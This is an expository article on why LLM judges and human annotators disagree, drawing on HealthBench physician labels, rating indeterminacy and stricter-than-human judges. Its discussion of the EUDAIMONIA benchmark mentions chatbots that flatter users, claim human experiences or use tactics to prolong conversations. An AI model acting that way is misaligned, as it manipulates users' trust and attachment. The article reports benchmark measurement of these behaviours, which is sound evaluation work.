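Two annotators can follow the same clear guideline and still label an item differently. When they do, an LLM judge can match only one of them, which limits judge–human agreement. The limit is easy to work out when two annotators answer yes or no for every item. If s is the share of items on which they split, and w is the share of the other items on which the judge contradicts both of them, then the judge disagrees with individual human labels at a rate of

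s/2 + (1 − s) × w

A better judge can reduce only w, while a better guideline can also reduce s, but only in cases where it could have resolved the annotators' disagreement.

### Physicians and HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well chatbots answer health questions. Physicians wrote its criteria, and a grader marks each as met or not met, so the standard is already decomposed. To test GPT-4.1 as the grader, OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' labels on 34 widely shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these labels from 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 cases, each a single response judged on a single criterion.

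The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They answered "met" 77% of the time, so if every case had two graders, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.36. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports similar raw agreement between two physicians (75.6%) but a kappa of 0.51, because its physicians used the two labels about equally often. These two physicians' scores for whole responses still differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is a perfect score.

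GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels. The physicians' disagreement limits how high a judge can score, but that limit is well above 0.709, although Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's score mainly reflects it. With two graders per case, a judge that matched every unanimous label would disagree with only 11% of individual labels, and its macro F1 could reach about 0.86. The true limit is somewhat lower, because some pairs of physicians will have agreed by chance on cases that would divide a larger group. One physician graded against another would score about 0.68, so GPT-4.1 did slightly better than a second physician but fell well short of 0.86.

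### What the splits have in common

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for factors that could explain why physicians disagreed. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance in the labels but only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. Knowing the criterion therefore helps predict whether a response will pass, but is of little use in predicting whether two physicians will disagree about it. A few unusual graders also explained little of the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

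The remaining 81.8% of the label variance includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in quality between responses, which physicians often recognized alike. Based on how often physicians disagreed about the same case, disagreement accounts for roughly 63% of the label variance.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise the limit on agreement, but their results leave more room for improvement than that suggests. On one of their measures, the criterion explains 3.9% of the variance in disagreement, so disagreement rates across criteria have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points around the average of 22.5%. If rewriting the criteria could lower every rate to one standard deviation below the average, more than a third of the disagreements would disappear. The study also compares only existing criteria from one benchmark, so it can't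 show what more precise criteria would achieve.

The clearest pattern involves missing information. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of the health questions according to the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

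Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians by 2.55. True medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, presumably because physicians can agree that a response should admit that the evidence is unsettled. They have a harder time agreeing on a response about a child's medicine when the parent hasn't given the child's weight. One physician may accept a general dosing rule, while another fails the response for not asking for the weight.

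Borgohain and Mariathas point out that these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But if the cases with missing context had divided physicians no more often than the others, this set would have had about 31% fewer splits. This estimate assumes the missing context caused the extra disagreement. Physicians may also have graded those questions on different criteria, and the published comparison doesn't mention adjusting for this.

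Adding the missing details to the question would be one remedy, but real users leave out details too. A guideline could instead require a response to ask for missing information whenever the safe answer depends on it.

The data can't show how much disagreement would remain after such changes, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. A 1–1 split looks the same whether a hundred physicians would divide 50–50 or 90–10. Agreement between two graders is also weak evidence of consensus. If 30% of physicians would fail a response, two physicians chosen at random would agree 58% of the time.

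No physician graded the same case twice, so slips and changes of mind can't be distinguished from lasting differences of opinion. Such slips and changes of mind may be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Fixing disagreement or recording it

On one view, annotators disagree because the guideline is unfinished. If they split over whether a wrong date matters, someone has to decide whether it does, and a majority vote only hides that no one has. The HealthBench result on missing context supports this view. People who hold it would leave out any item that no rule can settle, as Cresta's team did in *FECT*.

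Aroyo and Welty took the opposing view in a 2015 article, *Truth Is a Lie*, arguing that disagreement is information worth keeping. As Borgohain and Mariathas summarize the argument, disagreement comes from ambiguous content and differences between annotators as well as from vague guidelines. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, can depend on the reader's culture, and a rule that settles the question may impose one group's answer. But leaving out contested items means nobody learns how the judge handles them.

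Suppose 100 annotators see the sentence saying that the council closed the library in March, and 60 call it supported because the gist is right. The majority label is "supported", which leaves out the other 40 opinions. Suppose also that two judges each label the sentence many times. Judge X always answers "supported", and judge Y does so 45% of the time. X always matches the majority label and Y usually doesn't, but Y is closer to the full distribution of labels, because its rate of "supported" differs from the annotators' rate by 15 percentage points and X's differs by 40.

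Which judge is better depends on what the labels are for. If a publisher wants to hold back any sentence that at least a third of readers would reject, it should hold this one back, and it would do so using Y's answers but not X's. But the 60/40 split also depends on the guideline, and a rule about wrong dates could remove it.

Even the full distribution of labels doesn't show which other answers annotators considered reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study items for which a rater considers more than one answer reasonable but has to choose one. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose "supported" and 40 choose "unsupported". If half of the 60 also considered "unsupported" reasonable, 70% of the annotators would accept it. If none of them did, only 40% would. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the labels alone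 cannot distinguish these cases. A judge can therefore look worse than it is when it and a person would both rate two answers as reasonable but tend to choose different ones.

Their remedy is to let raters select every reasonable answer, or to add a label such as "maybe" for items where both answers are reasonable. Either change would have let Cresta's annotators record that a concerned customer might or might not count as frustrated, instead of dropping the claim. The extra label can also reduce the number of ratings needed. In simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of labels was about as good for selecting judges as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

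In a test on online comments, the measured agreement between LLM judges and people depended heavily on what raters had been unable to record. The dataset combines "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one label, so Guerdan and colleagues tried different assumptions about what share of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". Under each assumption, they measured how often each of five judges made the same decision as people about whether to allow a comment. Assuming that none of those people would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human decision on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. Assuming that 40% would have, Sonnet matched it on 42% and Mistral Small on 100%.

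Mistral Small's scores look like those of a judge that calls nearly every comment toxic, which would be right only if nearly every comment were toxic. The example therefore gives little reason to use that model, but it does show that an unmeasured quantity can reverse the ranking of two judges. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. It reports that the usual single-choice labels can lead developers to pick a judge that performs up to 31% worse than one chosen with the fuller labels.

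The two views suit different questions. Whoever commissions labels for a newspaper article can decide whether a wrong date matters, and should write that decision down. Nobody has the same authority over what offends people, so for those questions a distribution of labels is more accurate than a single label. It also costs more, because distinguishing a 60/40 split from an 80/20 split takes many annotators per item.

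### Similar kappas can hide different errors

Researchers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark that checks whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming human experiences. Two people labeled every response in each of its two tests. *MeditronFO* (2026) and *JHealthBench-L* make similar comparisons using HealthBench's physician labels. The table also includes two of the labels from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*.

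| Labels | Judge | Measure | Human–human | Judge–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Epistemic Authority*: whether a chatbot changes its claim | Llama 3.3 70B | Kappa | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| *Epistemic Authority*: whose authority the reply relies on | Llama 3.3 70B | Kappa | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, first test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kappa | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, second test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kappa | 0.73 | 0.65 |
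| *EUDAIMONIA*, second test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kappa | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, second test | GPT-5.4 | Kappa | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| HealthBench, all cases | Gemma-4-31B | Macro F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| HealthBench, 52 conversations | Several | Macro F1 | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |

Even when the two figures are fairly close, as they are in most rows, many of the judge's errors can fall on responses that people agree about. In the first *EUDAIMONIA* test, the two annotators split on 10 of 90 responses, and the judge disagreed with 24 of the 180 individual labels. Ten of those disagreements were unavoidable, because the judge had to contradict one annotator on each split. The other 14 came from seven responses on which both annotators disagreed with the judge.

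In the second test, the annotators split on 24 of 180 responses. Those splits account for 24 of Claude's 64 disagreements with individual labels, 24 of Gemini's 74 and 24 of GPT-5.4's 102. Most of each judge's disagreements could therefore disappear even if the annotators agreed with each other no more often.

The clearest example is flattery, where the annotators agreed on 18 of the 20 responses they checked, but each judge contradicted both of them on five or six of those 18. Yet the judges agreed well with one another about flattery across the whole benchmark, with kappas between 0.68 and 0.82, so they seem to share a standard that differs from the annotators'. The opposite happened with speech meant to sound human, such as filler words, where the annotators agreed on only 75% of responses but Claude matched their labels 82.5% of the time. The comparisons with annotators are rough because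 they cover only 20 responses per requirement.

A comparison with human agreement can also set a low bar. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its automated grader with three physicians. Each physician is scored against the other two, and a fourth settles disagreements. The paper accepts the grader if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the grader's 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. A smaller sample gives a wider interval, which makes the second condition easier to meet. Neither condition checks whether the grader's errors mostly run in one direction.

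### When the judge is stricter

In several recent studies, annotators disagreed with one another. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked three machine-learning experts per research goal to check AI-written research plans against lists of requirements, such as that a proposed system be fully automated. The three LLM judges agreed with the majority of experts 89 to 98% of the time when that majority said a plan failed a requirement, but only 22 to 49% of the time when it said the plan met the requirement.

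Goel and colleagues think the experts and the judges treated partial fulfillment differently. The experts tended to pass a requirement if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. The judges' instructions probably added to the difference. For each requirement, a judge had to consider seven general guidelines, including specific detail, overlooked flaws and cost, and could pass the plan only if it violated none of them. GPT-5-Thinking was the strictest judge on individual requirements, but it agreed with the experts most often (75%) when asked which of two plans was better.

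Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found the same direction of error in *The Culture Within*, which used a three-level scale. Their judges decided whether a chatbot's advice was aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with a country's documented customs, such as not opening a gift immediately in Indonesia. People called 59% of the answers aligned, while each of the two judges called about 49% aligned. On whether an answer was aligned, one judge disagreed with 15 of 105 human labels and was stricter in 13 of those cases. The other was stricter in 12 of its 14 disagreements. Answers that mention the custom as one option among several are a likely source of these disagreements, because the "partially aligned" label exists for such cases.

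Overstatement caused a similar dispute in Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, which checks whether YouTube videos support the claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro cites them for. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to the model's stricter reading of the label "overstated". Grok 4.1 Fast, given the same prompt, was more lenient than the annotator, accepting 14 claims that the annotator had rejected and rejecting six that the annotator had accepted. The estimated share of unsupported claims ranged from 3.7% to 18.7% depending on the judge.

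LLM judges therefore differ in strictness, and GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors in the TREC evaluation. Strictness can also vary by criterion. GPT-5.4 found tactics for prolonging a conversation in 79% of the *EUDAIMONIA* responses checked for them, while Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49% of the same responses. Huang and colleagues had revised the wording until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, so the wording may have suited Claude better. The judges ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order but gave them different violation rates, so rates from different judges aren't comparable.

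Many of these disputes are about where to draw a line, and a guideline can specify that. For research plans, it could say that a requirement is met if the plan addresses it, even without enough detail to carry it out. For customs, it could say that an answer is aligned only if it recommends the custom over the alternatives. For overstatement, it could say that changing "may help" to "helps" makes a claim unsupported, but rounding a number does not. The opposite rules would improve agreement just as much, provided that the annotators and the judge both receive them. Specifying which label to use when a rater can't decide would also help.

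None of these studies tested such a rule, so the size of the gain is unknown. The closest evidence comes from the RAGTruth checklist, which agreed much better with the annotators after Opus revised it using their labels.

Disagreements about flattery would be harder to settle this way. The *EUDAIMONIA* design code forbids praise "beyond what a polite human would" give, so each rater has to decide how much praise is polite. A ban on all unrequested praise would be much easier to apply consistently, but a chatbot would then fail for ordinary politeness.
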